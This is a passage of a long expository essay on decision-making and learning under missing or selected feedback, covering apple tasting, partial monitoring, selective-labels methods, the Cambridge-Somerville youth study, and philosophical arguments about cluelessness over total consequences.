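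With a bad supplier, that is bound to happen eventually. With a good one, the chance that it ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, by a standard result about random walks. So she eventually discovers every bad supplier she mistook for a good one, but she gives up on about 43% of the good ones and never learns that they were good.

She could do better by looking further ahead, because an engine she orders today also helps her decide on later orders. If she waited until failures outnumbered passes by three, she would abandon only (0.3/0.7)³, or about 8%, of the good suppliers. But she would also buy more bad engines, and she would still abandon some good suppliers under any rule that lets her stop ordering.

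She gets this result even though her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 new suppliers, she will on average abandon all 50 bad ones and about 21 of the good ones. About 30% of the suppliers she abandons are good, which is exactly the probability she gave each of them. But if she forgets the 30% and remembers only that she was right to leave, she will believe that all 71 or so are bad. About 21 of them are good, but she will have no experience that contradicts her belief.

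Avoiding things may also be rewarding in itself. In *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, people sorted items to earn rewards or escape penalties, and they could skip a trial instead of answering. A model fitted to their choices suggests that those who skipped more often found the message after a skipped trial rewarding. It made no significant difference whether the message told them what they had missed or only acknowledged the skip. The finding is tentative because it was inferred from people's behaviour rather than from asking them. If it is right, even some people who learn what they missed may go on avoiding it.

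The backers could keep a mistaken belief about sealed habitats in the same way. If the first crew quarrels and the backers never build another habitat, they will never find out whether they merely picked the wrong crew.

### When someone else chooses the examples

A learner can receive selected evidence even if she did not select it herself. Business books often describe what a handful of successful companies have in common without checking how many failed companies had it too. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested whether such examples persuade people who know that somebody picked the examples.

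In one experiment, researchers recruited 1,650 people online to bet on whether a graduate or a college dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. One group first saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated. Another saw the same five companies with founders who had dropped out. Each company had a founder of each kind. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon had graduated and Daniel Ek had not. A third group saw no examples. Everyone who saw examples also read that there were many examples of the other kind. The analysis kept only the 1,317 people who showed that they understood the set-up, including how the examples had been selected.

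Of the people who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on a graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. Most people in every group were at least fairly confident. Many offered explanations, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative, although the experiment had given them no reason to think that education mattered.

The 55-percentage-point difference probably exaggerates how far beliefs moved, because someone almost undecided can switch sides after a very small change of mind. The stakes were also low, since a correct bet paid a dollar and the chance of winning it was about one in 500. Still, participants' confidence moved in the same direction as their bets, and real success stories usually come with a more persuasive narrative and fewer warnings.

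A collection of successes is not always worthless. By Bayes' theorem,

P(success given the feature) / P(success) = P(feature given success) / P(feature).

If a feature is more common among successes than among all cases, then cases with that feature succeed more often than average. But a reader can use this only if the successes she sees are representative and she knows how common the feature is overall. Suppose the backers read about ten old island settlements that lasted for centuries, and eight of them had a strict founder. If 80% of all settlements had strict founders, this is no evidence that strictness helps. The backers will have trouble learning the overall percentage, because a settlement that starved in its first winter probably left few records.

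Even a complete record of results can mislead if somebody chose whom to include. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen consider a new treatment that is given to the healthiest patients instead of random ones. Good results become more likely, but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works. Suppose random patients recover 70% of the time if the treatment works and 40% if it doesn't. A recovery is then 1.75 times as likely if the treatment works. If the healthiest patients recover 95% of the time when the treatment works and 85% when it doesn't, a recovery is only about 1.1 times as likely if it works. A doctor who sees nearly all of the healthiest patients recover may well feel surer that the treatment works than one who sees 70% of random patients recover, but has much less reason to be.

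### Advisers who agree

Sources can also select what they report to suit the listener. In Niehaus's model, charities withhold information that would spoil a donor's pleasure. Listeners often add to this selection by choosing sources they expect to agree with. Einhorn and Hogarth ask how many people test their political or religious beliefs by reading newspapers and books opposed to their own views.

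Suppose a backer thinks that the colony has a 60% chance of thriving and asks three advisers, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If they form their opinions independently, each one who agrees with her multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. Her odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If all three agree, they become

1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96 to 1,

and she should be about 99% sure. If the advisers simply repeat whatever she thinks, their agreement is worth nothing and she should stay at 60%. The conversations might sound exactly the same.

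Most agreeable people are somewhere in between. Say each adviser flatters her half the time and gives an honest opinion the other half. Each adviser then agrees with her 90% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong, so each agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.5. Three agreements should leave her about 84% sure. The advisers disagree 10% of the time if she is right and 40% of the time if she is wrong, so each disagreement divides her odds by 4, just as it would if they never flattered her. She would be wrong to discount everything they say because they tend to be nice.

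Agreement can be misleading even when nobody is trying to please. In the experiments in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), some people estimated an uncertain quantity before seeing an adviser's estimate, and others saw the adviser's estimate first. Someone who has already heard a figure may settle on one close to it and then treat the match as a sign that both are right. If the backers tell their advisers "we think 60%" before asking for their opinions, three replies near 60% are much weaker support than they would be if the advisers had not heard the number.

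### Taking the record to the colony

Suppose the backers now hire the employer from the first example to assess settlements. She has judged 1,000 proposals for settlements near home, approved 200 at random without realising it, and seen 120 of those succeed. She tells the backers that she is right 92% of the time and approves the colony.

Take the lower value of 60 for a thriving colony. If the backers read her record as a 92% chance of success, the launch is worth

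0.92 × 60 + 0.08 × (−20) = 53.6,

far more than the 30 they could get by spending the money at home. But most of the 92% comes from rejections that nobody checked, and the colony is not a rejection. The relevant figure is how often the proposals she approved went on to succeed, which is 60%. At that figure the launch is worth 28, and they should keep the money at home.

The backers could still go wrong if they looked only at the approved proposals. Perhaps 160 of the 200 succeeded because the funders sent food and engineers whenever a settlement near home got into trouble. The 80% success rate would be accurate for settlements that somebody could rescue, and applying it to the launch would make the launch worth 44. But nobody will be able to send the colony anything once it is out of contact, so the backers would be counting on help the settlers won't get.

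An employer may discover her mistakes, because a rival may hire one of the people she turned away or a legislature may force her to hire fifty of them. No similar event can reveal what happened to the colony, and an agent who pursues many such goals may even add outcomes she never saw to her record. Suppose a backer launches ten ships, each with a 60% chance of success. She should expect about four to fail. But if she records the most likely outcome whenever she can't see the real one, she will remember ten thriving colonies when she decides whether to launch an eleventh ship.

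## What can an agent learn when part of the feedback is always missing?

An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done, but it could find out by hiring a few applicants it would normally reject. Computer scientists have used a problem about apples to work out when this kind of experiment is worthwhile.

### Biting doubtful apples

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied a learner that judges apples one at a time and finds out whether an apple was good only if it bites. Biting a bad apple and throwing away a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner never discovers the second kind. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, point out that email filters have the same problem, because people seldom check their spam folders.

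Suppose there are unlimited kinds of apple, only one kind is good, and the learner doesn't know which. If it were told the truth about every apple, it would need to make only one mistake, because it could reject everything until it heard that it had thrown away a good apple, then accept that kind from then on. Without that feedback, a learner that rejects everything may throw away good apples forever, and one that accepts everything may eat thousands of bad ones.

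A better plan is to reject most apples but bite each one with a small probability *p*. Over *T* apples, the learner wastes at most about *pT* bites, and it throws away about 1/*p* good apples on average before it bites one. The total,

*pT* + 1/*p*,

is smallest when *p* = 1/√*T*. With 10,000 apples, the learner should bite one in a hundred, and it can expect at most about 100 bad bites and 100 lost apples. Long and colleagues also proved a lower limit. In this example, no learner can guarantee an average of fewer than 25 mistakes.

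If every kind is good except one, the problem is much easier. The learner bites everything and makes only one mistake, the first time it bites the bad kind. The two problems are equally easy with full feedback. Without it, the lasting mistake is wrongly rejecting a good kind, as it was with the backer's engine suppliers.

Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a learner can learn the same things without choosing any bites at random, provided that one of the fixed rules it is considering sorts the apples perfectly. Suppose only one kind of apple is good, and the learner tries a kind only after rejecting it 100 times. Among 10,000 apples, at most 100 kinds can turn up that often, so the learner makes at most about 200 mistakes, by rejecting up to 100 good apples and biting up to 100 bad ones.

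A shopper at a market stall can also choose which apple to judge next, and a company can choose which applicants to interview first. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, found that choosing the order makes some problems easier, but not the one where only one kind of apple is good. The number of mistakes in that problem still grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples.

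These bites are worth taking only because the agent will have more apples to judge. As with the test of two ship designs, information has no value to an agent with no decisions left to make.

### Learning without seeing the loss

In apple tasting, the learner learns the result whenever it bites. *Partial monitoring* is a more general theory, in which a learner may never see how well it has done. A partial monitoring game has two tables, which give the loss and the signal for every combination of act and outcome. The learner knows both tables, but in each round it sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single act that would have been best in hindsight.

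In an example adapted from *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), an email filter can also answer "don't know". This answer incurs a loss of *c* for any email and reveals the email's true label.

| Act | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Signal if spam | Signal if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call it spam | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Call it genuine | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
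| Say "don't know" | *c* | *c* | "spam" | "genuine" |

The filter never learns whether a guess was right, but it can still learn which guess is better. Suppose that 30 of 100 emails are spam and that the filter answers "don't know" to one email in ten, chosen at random. On average, it sees three "spam" signals and seven "genuine" ones. It multiplies the difference of four by ten, because it saw signals for only a tenth of the emails, and gets 40. This is the difference between the loss from calling everything spam (70) and the loss from calling everything genuine (30).

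This works because the signals contain enough information to recover the difference between the losses. In general, let ℓ(*a*, *i*) be the loss from act *a* when the outcome is *i*, and let *s*(*c*, *i*) be the signal that act *c* would produce. A learner can compare acts *a* and *b* if there are numbers *v* such that

Σ_*c* *v*(*c*, *s*(*c*, *i*)) = ℓ(*a*, *i*) − ℓ(*b*, *i*) for every outcome *i*.

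The learner can assign a number to each pair of an act and a signal so that, for any outcome, the numbers for the signals each act would have produced add up to the difference in loss between the two acts being compared. To compare "spam" with "genuine" in the email game, it assigns −1 to the signal "spam", +1 to the signal "genuine" and 0 to a blank.

Without the option of saying "don't know", every signal is blank. The left side of the equation is then the same number for both outcomes, but the right side has to be −1 for spam and +1 for genuine, so no choice of numbers can satisfy it. The filter can't distinguish a world in which every email is spam from one in which every email is genuine. If it calls a share *q* of *T* emails spam, it loses (1 − *q*)*T* in the first world and *qT* in the second. At least one of these losses is *T*/2 or more, although in each world there is a label that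 would have lost nothing if given to every email.

### Four classes of problem

A game is *globally observable* if the learner can make such a comparison between any two acts that compete to be best. It is *locally observable* if comparing two acts that can tie for best requires only signals from acts that are also best when those two tie. In a locally observable game, the learner can gather information by doing things that are sensible anyway.

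In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), Antos, Bartók and colleagues sorted nearly all games with two outcomes into four classes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes. The growth rates below are for the best possible learner facing the worst sequence of outcomes, and the last column ignores constant factors.

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | After 1,000,000 rounds |
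|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One act is best whatever happens | None | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √*T* | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | *T* | 1,000,000 |

The email game is easy or hard depending on *c*, the loss from answering "don't know". When spam and genuine emails are equally common, a guess has an average loss of 0.5. If *c* is 0.5 or less, "don't know" is sometimes as good as any other act, and the game is easy. If *c* is higher, "don't know" is never the best act, so the filter uses it only to gain information, and the game is hard.

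A rough calculation explains the exponent of two thirds. If the filter accepts a loss to get information *m* times, those losses add up to an amount proportional to *m*. Its estimate of which guess is better is then off by about 1/√*m*, which adds a loss of about *T*/√*m* over all *T* rounds. The two losses are equal when *m* = *T*^(2/3).

Apple tasting is an easy game because biting, the action that gives feedback, is often the right choice anyway. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) use it to model a service that answers questions with a cheap language model or pays for a stronger one. The service finds out whether the cheap model's answer was right only when it pays for the stronger model.

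### What a hopeless game leaves open

A game can be hopeless even if the learner sees most of what happens. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with six outcomes. Across these outcomes, in order, one act loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the other loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The learner can identify the first four outcomes but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. The second act is better in both, by 3 in the fifth and by 5 in the sixth.

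A learner can know which act is better in each round and still not know which is better overall. Suppose that in 100 rounds the first outcome occurs 40 times and one of the last two occurs 60 times. The first act gains 40 × 5 = 200 over the second in the 40 rounds. In the other 60, the second act gains 60 × 3 = 180 over the first if the outcome is always the fifth, and 60 × 5 = 300 if it is always the sixth. The learner therefore can't tell which act has the higher total. Similarly, an agent may be sure that an unseen effect is good and still need to know how good it is.

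Hopelessness limits what an agent can learn from its signals, but the agent may still act rationally and even do well. If a filter's designers already know that nine emails in ten are genuine, the filter can call every email genuine and lose only 0.1 per email on average. It can't use its signals to do better or to find out whether the designers are wrong. But the designers' knowledge may come from experience outside the game.

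If the backers launched a thousand colony ships, heard from none of them and knew nothing else, they would be playing a hopeless game. But they do know something else, because they have tested engines and habitats near home. The mathematics shows that launching more ships won't improve their 60% estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate unreasonable.

At the other extreme, an agent in a trivial game needs no feedback, because one act is best whatever happens. The backers would be in this position if funding a ship were better than keeping the money at home even when the ship was lost.

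All four classes assume that the table of losses is given. The theory describes how an agent can learn which act leads to less loss, but a backer who is unsure whether a thriving colony is worth 100 or 60 is unsure which numbers belong in the table.

### When a reward is only sometimes visible

In the games above, an act doesn't change the rounds that follow. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) deals with agents whose acts have lasting effects. Computer scientists usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process, in which each act moves the agent from one state to another and earns it a numerical reward. In a *monitored* Markov decision process, the agent still earns a reward at every step, and every reward counts towards its total, but it sometimes sees a blank instead of the number.

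In one example, the agent can see some rewards only if it goes to a button and presses it. Pressing the button is not part of the best course of action, but an agent that never presses it can't learn what the best course is, even if it sees plenty of other rewards. Such learners are often optimistic, meaning they assume an unfamiliar action is good until experience shows otherwise. If the reward stays hidden, an optimistic agent never finds out that an action is useless and could repeat it forever.

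Earlier models covered only some kinds of missing feedback. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that in some, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty, and in others, where a person supplies the guidance, the reward is either always or never visible. When a monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward, visibility can depend on chance or on what the agent did much earlier.

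An agent can also learn to predict rewards from those it has seen and use the predictions when a reward is hidden. The simplest version keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and act, so it needs to have seen a reward for each one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that this requirement greatly restricts the method's use. An agent can avoid the requirement by generalising from similar cases, but then it relies on their resemblance, as the backers do when they go from a test habitat to a colony. If no reward is ever visible, the process is hopeless.

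### Accepting some cases at random

The employer can do the equivalent of biting doubtful apples by hiring some applicants she would otherwise reject. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants look strong and she hires them all. She also hires 80 of the other 800 by lottery. 150 of the 200 who looked strong succeed, and so do 40 of the 80 hired by lottery.

Her overall success rate is 190 out of 280, or 68%, but that is not the rate for all applicants. Each person hired by lottery had a one in ten chance of being hired and so stands for ten people like them. The estimate for the whole group is therefore

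(150 + 40 × 10) / 1,000 = 55%.

Dividing each result by its chance of being seen also turned the email filter's difference of four into 40. This makes the estimate noisier, since one more lucky success among the 80 would raise it by a whole percentage point.

Managers must accept whoever the lottery picks. If they quietly replace the least promising winners, the rest no longer represent the people she rejected. She must also give the winners the same training and support as everyone else.

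Without a lottery, she can try to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired from old records and use that as the weight. This needs two stronger assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses. The first is that, among people with the same record, who was hired is unrelated to how well they would have done. This fails if an interviewer noticed something important and didn't write it down. The second is that every kind of person had some chance of being hired, which fails if the company never hired anyone without a degree.

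De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything relevant. They suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes by assuming that, if experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, those cases would have turned out badly. That may be reasonable for doctors who have good independent evidence about a disease. But the employer made the same assumption when she concluded that all 800 of her rejections were right.

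### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant jailed until trial can't fail to appear, so nobody learns whether detaining him was necessary. A court can hardly release defendants by lottery to see who commits another crime. However, judges differ in how many people they release, and cases are often assigned to them almost at random.

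Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 of them fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 fail to appear. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus ten more, then about four of those ten fail to appear. This gives an estimated failure rate of 40% for defendants whom only the strict judge would detain.

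In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare judges with an algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their method, called contraction, as a heuristic. Contraction starts with the people a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. In the example, the algorithm would detain the ten of those 90 people it rates riskiest. If eight of those ten had failed to appear, only ten failures would remain among the 80 it released, compared with the strict judge's 14. Using contraction, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that algorithms could do better than some judges.

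The comparison depends on the judges seeing similar defendants. The estimate of 40% also requires them to rank defendants in roughly the same order, and they may not. If one judge worries most about drugs and another about violence, the lenient judge will detain some people whom the strict one would release. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how judges who interpret evidence differently can violate even a weaker form of this assumption. Neither method provides any information about the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained.

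### Bounding what is missing

An agent that can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest figures that the missing results allow. The employer in the earlier example hired 200 of 1,000 applicants and saw 120 succeed. The share of good applicants could be anywhere from 12%, if all 800 of the others would have failed, to 92%, if they would all have succeeded. The true figure, 60%, lies in this range, but the range is 80 percentage points wide.

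She can narrow the range by assuming that the rejected applicants would have succeeded at least half as often as those she hired, but no more often than them. If so, between 240 and 480 of the 800 rejected applicants were good, and the overall share of good applicants is between 36% and 60%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops a more refined version of this approach for cases where something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome.

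Bounds show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. The data contribute nothing directly to a conclusion about the colony, so without assumptions, its chance of thriving could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Updating on how the evidence was selected

An agent can also count how evidence reached it as part of the evidence. Suppose a company runs ten test habitats and sends its backers a report on one, which succeeded. Each habitat has an 80% chance of success if the design is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. The backers think the design is equally likely to be good or bad.

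If the company picked the habitat at random, the report is twice as likely with a good design, and the backers should be 67% sure that the design is good. If the company looked for a success to report, it would almost certainly have found one either way. With a bad design, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 99.4%,

so the backers should stay at about 50%. If they think that the two ways of choosing are equally likely, the report has a 90% chance with a good design and about a 70% chance with a bad one, and they should be about 56% sure.

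In each case, they ask how likely they were to receive the report and not only how likely the habitat was to succeed. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after a report *r* is proportional to

P(*H*) × P(*r* reaches the agent given *H*).

The same formula applies to silence. If a company always announces its successes and has announced none, the backers have strong evidence that the habitats failed. But the colony will be silent whether or not it thrives, so its silence should not change their estimate.

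To use this remedy, an agent needs a reasonable idea of how the evidence was chosen, though nobody has to see the missing cases. If it has no idea, it can't judge how much weight to give a report.

### The boys of Cambridge and Somerville

In 1939, a programme in two Massachusetts cities began trying to keep boys out of crime. Its founder, the physician Richard Clarke Cabot, believed in what he called directed friendship. Paid counsellors visited the boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. The counsellors took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, sent them to summer camps and advised their families. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) describe the accompanying study in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*.

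Psychologists matched the boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the programme. The other received no special services. After wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some pairs, 253 boys remained in each group.

Assessments of the programme in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in the 1970s, she found that those who had been in the programme had done worse than the others, even though many of them praised it and said that it had helped them. They were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes and to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness. They also had less prestigious jobs and more high blood pressure and heart trouble, and more of them had died before the age of 35.

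The men may have been honest and grateful. They could remember their counsellors' kindness and see how their own lives had turned out, but not how they would have lived without the programme. McCord could use the other group to estimate that, but the comparison showed only the average difference between the groups, not what the programme had done to any particular man.

Welsh and colleagues followed the men for 72 years after the programme ended and looked only at deaths. By then, 231 men from the programme had died, at a median age of 69, compared with 215 from the other group, at a median age of 70. Eighteen men from the programme and 14 from the other group had died before the age of 40. None of the differences in mortality was statistically significant, and Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harm seen in middle age did not persist.

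That conclusion is a little too reassuring. So many of the men had died that comparing the number of deaths in each group could no longer reveal much. When Welsh and colleagues compared how quickly the men had died, they estimated an 18% higher death rate for those in the programme, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 41% higher. This is consistent with both no effect and considerable harm. A study of deaths also doesn't test McCord's findings about crime and alcohol.

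The backers could use Cabot's method for settlements near home. If they had enough money for half of the suitable proposals, they could match the proposals in pairs, toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to fund, and compare the funded places with the unfunded ones. If they asked only the settlers they had helped, they would probably hear a lot of praise but couldn't make that comparison.

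## If the total effects of an act can never be known, is there reason to prefer it?

If the backers paired settlements and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to fund, as Cabot's programme did with boys, they would learn how their money changes the outcomes they record, but nothing about effects that nobody thought to record or that begin after the records end. For a backer who wants the world to go better overall, counting everyone equally wherever and whenever they live, those effects may matter far more than anything a study can measure.

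In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody can choose acts by their total consequences, because the effects people can't foresee far outweigh the ones they can. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which leads, many generations later, to the birth of Adolf Hitler.

Far smaller acts can have such effects. If a backer holds a door for a stranger, he gets home a few seconds later, and any child he conceives that night will probably come from a different sperm cell and so be a different person. That person will delay others in turn, and after enough centuries the world may contain an entirely different set of people, including different tyrants and doctors. The stranger's convenience is negligible by comparison.

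### Symmetrical effects and opposed reasons

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. Holding the door might lead to a tyrant's birth, but so might letting it close, and there is no more reason to expect one than the other. She called this simple cluelessness. Suppose that launching the ship is better than spending the money at home by 22, on the backers' original figures, and that its unforeseeable effects are equally likely to add or subtract a million. The expected advantage is

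22 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 22.

The chance that launching turns out better is only about a half, but the backers still have a reason to launch.

Greaves thought that cases of complex cluelessness are harder. In these cases, an agent has reasons to expect particular large effects in opposite directions, and can't say how they balance. For example, a donation to a charity that prevents malaria saves children, who will grow up, work, have families and eat meat. Some of these effects make the donation better overall, and others make it worse.

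The backers have the same trouble. Their ship might teach people at home to live within narrow limits, which could prevent wars over resources, but its engines could also be the basis of a terrible weapon. Say that preventing the wars would be worth 400 and the weapon would cost 400, and that the evidence puts the probability of each somewhere between 10% and 30%. The advantage of launching could then be as low as

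22 + 0.1 × 400 − 0.3 × 400 = −58

or as high as

22 + 0.3 × 400 − 0.1 × 400 = 102.

They could use 20% for both and get 22 again, but that would assume a balance which their evidence doesn't support.

### Three premises

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the problem to every choice. His argument rests on unawareness, the condition of having failed to conceive of some relevant possibilities, or of conceiving them only coarsely. It concerns impartial preferences, which here means preferences based on comparing acts' consequences for everyone. It has three premises:

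1. The normative premise says that an agent has good grounds for an impartial preference only if she in some sense expects that an idealised version of herself would give the preferred act a higher expected value. The idealised self has the same evidence, but can reason through all the possible consequences.
2. The conceptual premise says that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect her idealised self to rank one act above the other, or to rank them equal.
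3. The empirical premise says that people's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has good grounds for an impartial preference between any two acts.

The first premise requires only that the agent's reason for preferring an act be a reason to think its total consequences are better. She doesn't have to calculate anything or know what her idealised self would conclude. Under the second premise, she can't avoid the problem by assigning each act an exact expected value, or by insisting on a best guess about which act is better even without exact numbers.

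DiGiovanni objects that choosing an exact number would be arbitrary, however easy it was to choose. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, answers that this confuses two questions, since an agent's evidence may support one particular probability even if she has no procedure for finding it. That is possible, but if two backers settle on 12% and 28% from the same evidence, and neither can point to anything the other has missed, it is hard to see what makes one of them right.

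### Expected value without a single number

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) represents an agent's coarse understanding with a set of expected values instead of a single one. The agent lists the hypotheses she has thought of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She imagines more detailed versions of each hypothesis, gives each version a value, and considers all the reasonable ways of dividing the probability among them.

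"The colony thrives", for instance, covers a colony that lives in peace with its neighbours and one that conquers them. Suppose the first is worth 100 in total and the second −300. If one reasonable distribution gives peace a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, a thriving colony is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 20

on one and

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−300) = −220

on the other. The backers' figure of 100 counted only the settlers.

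Let *P* be the set of reasonable distributions, and let EV_*p*(*a*) be the expected value of act *a* on distribution *p*. DiGiovanni's rule for comparing acts is:

*a* is better than *b* if and only if EV_*p*(*a*) > EV_*p*(*b*) for every *p* in *P*.

If neither act is better and they are not equal on every distribution, they are incomparable. The rule compares the acts one distribution at a time, so they can be comparable even when the ranges of their values overlap. For example, if launching is worth 40 on one distribution and 140 on another, and staying at home is worth 30 and 130, launching is better by 10 on both.

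Incomparability is different from indifference. A backer who was indifferent between launching and staying would choose to launch if someone added a medicine chest worth 1 to the ship. But if the advantage of launching runs from −58 to 102, the chest shifts the range to −57 to 103, and the acts remain incomparable.

DiGiovanni's example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. He estimates that it could lower the probability of an AI takeover followed by space colonisation by as much as 2 percentage points or, by making companies complacent, raise it by as much as 1. He says that his figures are "pulled out of thin air", because nothing justifies more exact ones. But the result depends heavily on where the ranges end. If the evidence ruled out any rise in the risk of takeover, that part of the case for the research would be secure. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes,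 think that no reasonable distribution makes work on AI risk nearly as ineffective as his argument requires. They disagree with him about the third premise, which the arithmetic can't settle.

### Where missing feedback matters

An obvious objection is that people can choose a sandwich sensibly despite being unaware of many things. DiGiovanni replies that coarse understanding prevents a comparison only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A backer choosing an engine supplier may overlook a great deal, but she can still choose if one supplier is better however she fills in the gaps.

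He gives two conditions for an agent to trust her judgement about effects on a given scale. She must understand in depth the mechanisms that produce those effects, and she must have evidence of consistent success in similar cases. These closely resemble the conditions under which a record of tested beliefs carries over to untested ones. He thinks that judgements about total consequences meet neither condition. The mechanisms include the development of superintelligent machines and civilisations spread across space, which nobody has observed. The record is also discouraging, because altruists keep discovering considerations that could reverse their conclusions. For example, many of them thought saving a child was plainly good until somebody raised the effect on the animals the child would eat.

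Missing feedback matters mainly to the second condition, because nobody has observed the total consequences of an act and so nobody has a record of judging them correctly. It also matters to the first, because people usually learn about mechanisms by testing them. But it is irrelevant to the normative premise, which is about what counts as an impartial reason, and to the conceptual premise, which would apply equally to an agent who expected a full report of the consequences next year.

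A lack of feedback also doesn't make an agent clueless by itself. The dying mother will never learn what became of her savings, but she knows enough about banks and children to prefer putting the money in a safe account over leaving it with a careless thief.

DiGiovanni offers his two conditions as jointly sufficient, so a very good understanding might also be enough without a record. Physicists trust their calculations about galaxies from which they will never receive another signal. But the backers have no comparable theory of what civilisations do.

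### Why success can't choose the method

In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we can't avoid these questions by using whatever way of forming beliefs and making decisions works best, as many people would prefer to do. They consider several meanings of "works best" and argue that none of them settles the matter. *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* recommends the piece as background to DiGiovanni's argument.

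Choosing rationally without knowing an act's total effects might mean never choosing a plan that is certain to do worse than another. The classic arguments from betting show that an agent who avoids sure losses behaves as if she had exact probabilities. They don't establish which probabilities, or that she must use any when she decides. An agent with a set of probability distributions can also avoid sure losses by picking a plan that no other plan beats on every distribution and sticking to it.

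It might instead mean doing well in the long run. But the mathematical results about learners whose regret shrinks over time assume that the learner sees relevant outcomes and can keep trying. An agent never sees the total consequences of an act, and some mistakes, such as human extinction, make it impossible to try again.

A method's past success supports using it again only where similar mechanisms are at work, and the belief that they are needs its own justification. If that justification is another record of success, it needs justifying in the same way. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the chain has to end in principles, such as Occam's razor, that people accept for reasons other than success. This seems right, and it applies to DiGiovanni as much as to his opponents, because no record of success could justify his preference for suspending judgement where the evidence doesn't settle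 the answer.

*The Learning Trap*, an entry in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, compares simulated agents that act on exact probabilities with agents that don't. Usefully, the programmer of a simulation can see every consequence. But the programmer also decides which worlds the agents face and how often. DiGiovanni's general reply to claims about better performance is that such a choice already assumes an exact probability distribution over problems.

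The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggested in 2020 that agents can use heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of comparing expected values. The same answer applies to their suggestion. A rule such as "help the people you can see" may be excellent, but it gives someone an impartial reason only if it is connected with better total consequences, and the rule itself doesn't establish that connection.

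### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill accepts that any act may do enormous unforeseen harm, but thinks the chance of unforeseen good cancels this out. The agent can then decide based on the effects she can estimate. This is a good answer for effects like those of holding a door.

DiGiovanni denies that an agent can generally assume the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. When she discovers a new consideration, she learns something about the ones she hasn't discovered, and there is no reason her revised view of them should still be exactly balanced. One reader welcomed this, since the agent could simply revise her estimate in the direction the discovery indicates. DiGiovanni answered that her evidence supports revisions in several directions, and it is unclear what the overall revision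 should be.

The side effects people think of may be a biased sample of all the side effects. Suppose the backers have thought of eight good side effects of launching and four bad ones, all about equally important. If they notice good and bad effects equally easily, there are probably more good ones among those they have missed. But if their love of space travel makes them twice as likely to notice a good effect as a bad one, the true numbers are about even, and if it makes them four times as likely, the bad effects outnumber the good by two to one. An agent with a reliable estimate of her own bias could correct for it, but the backers would have to choose a figure between one and four with very little evidence.

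### Guesses that are slightly better than chance

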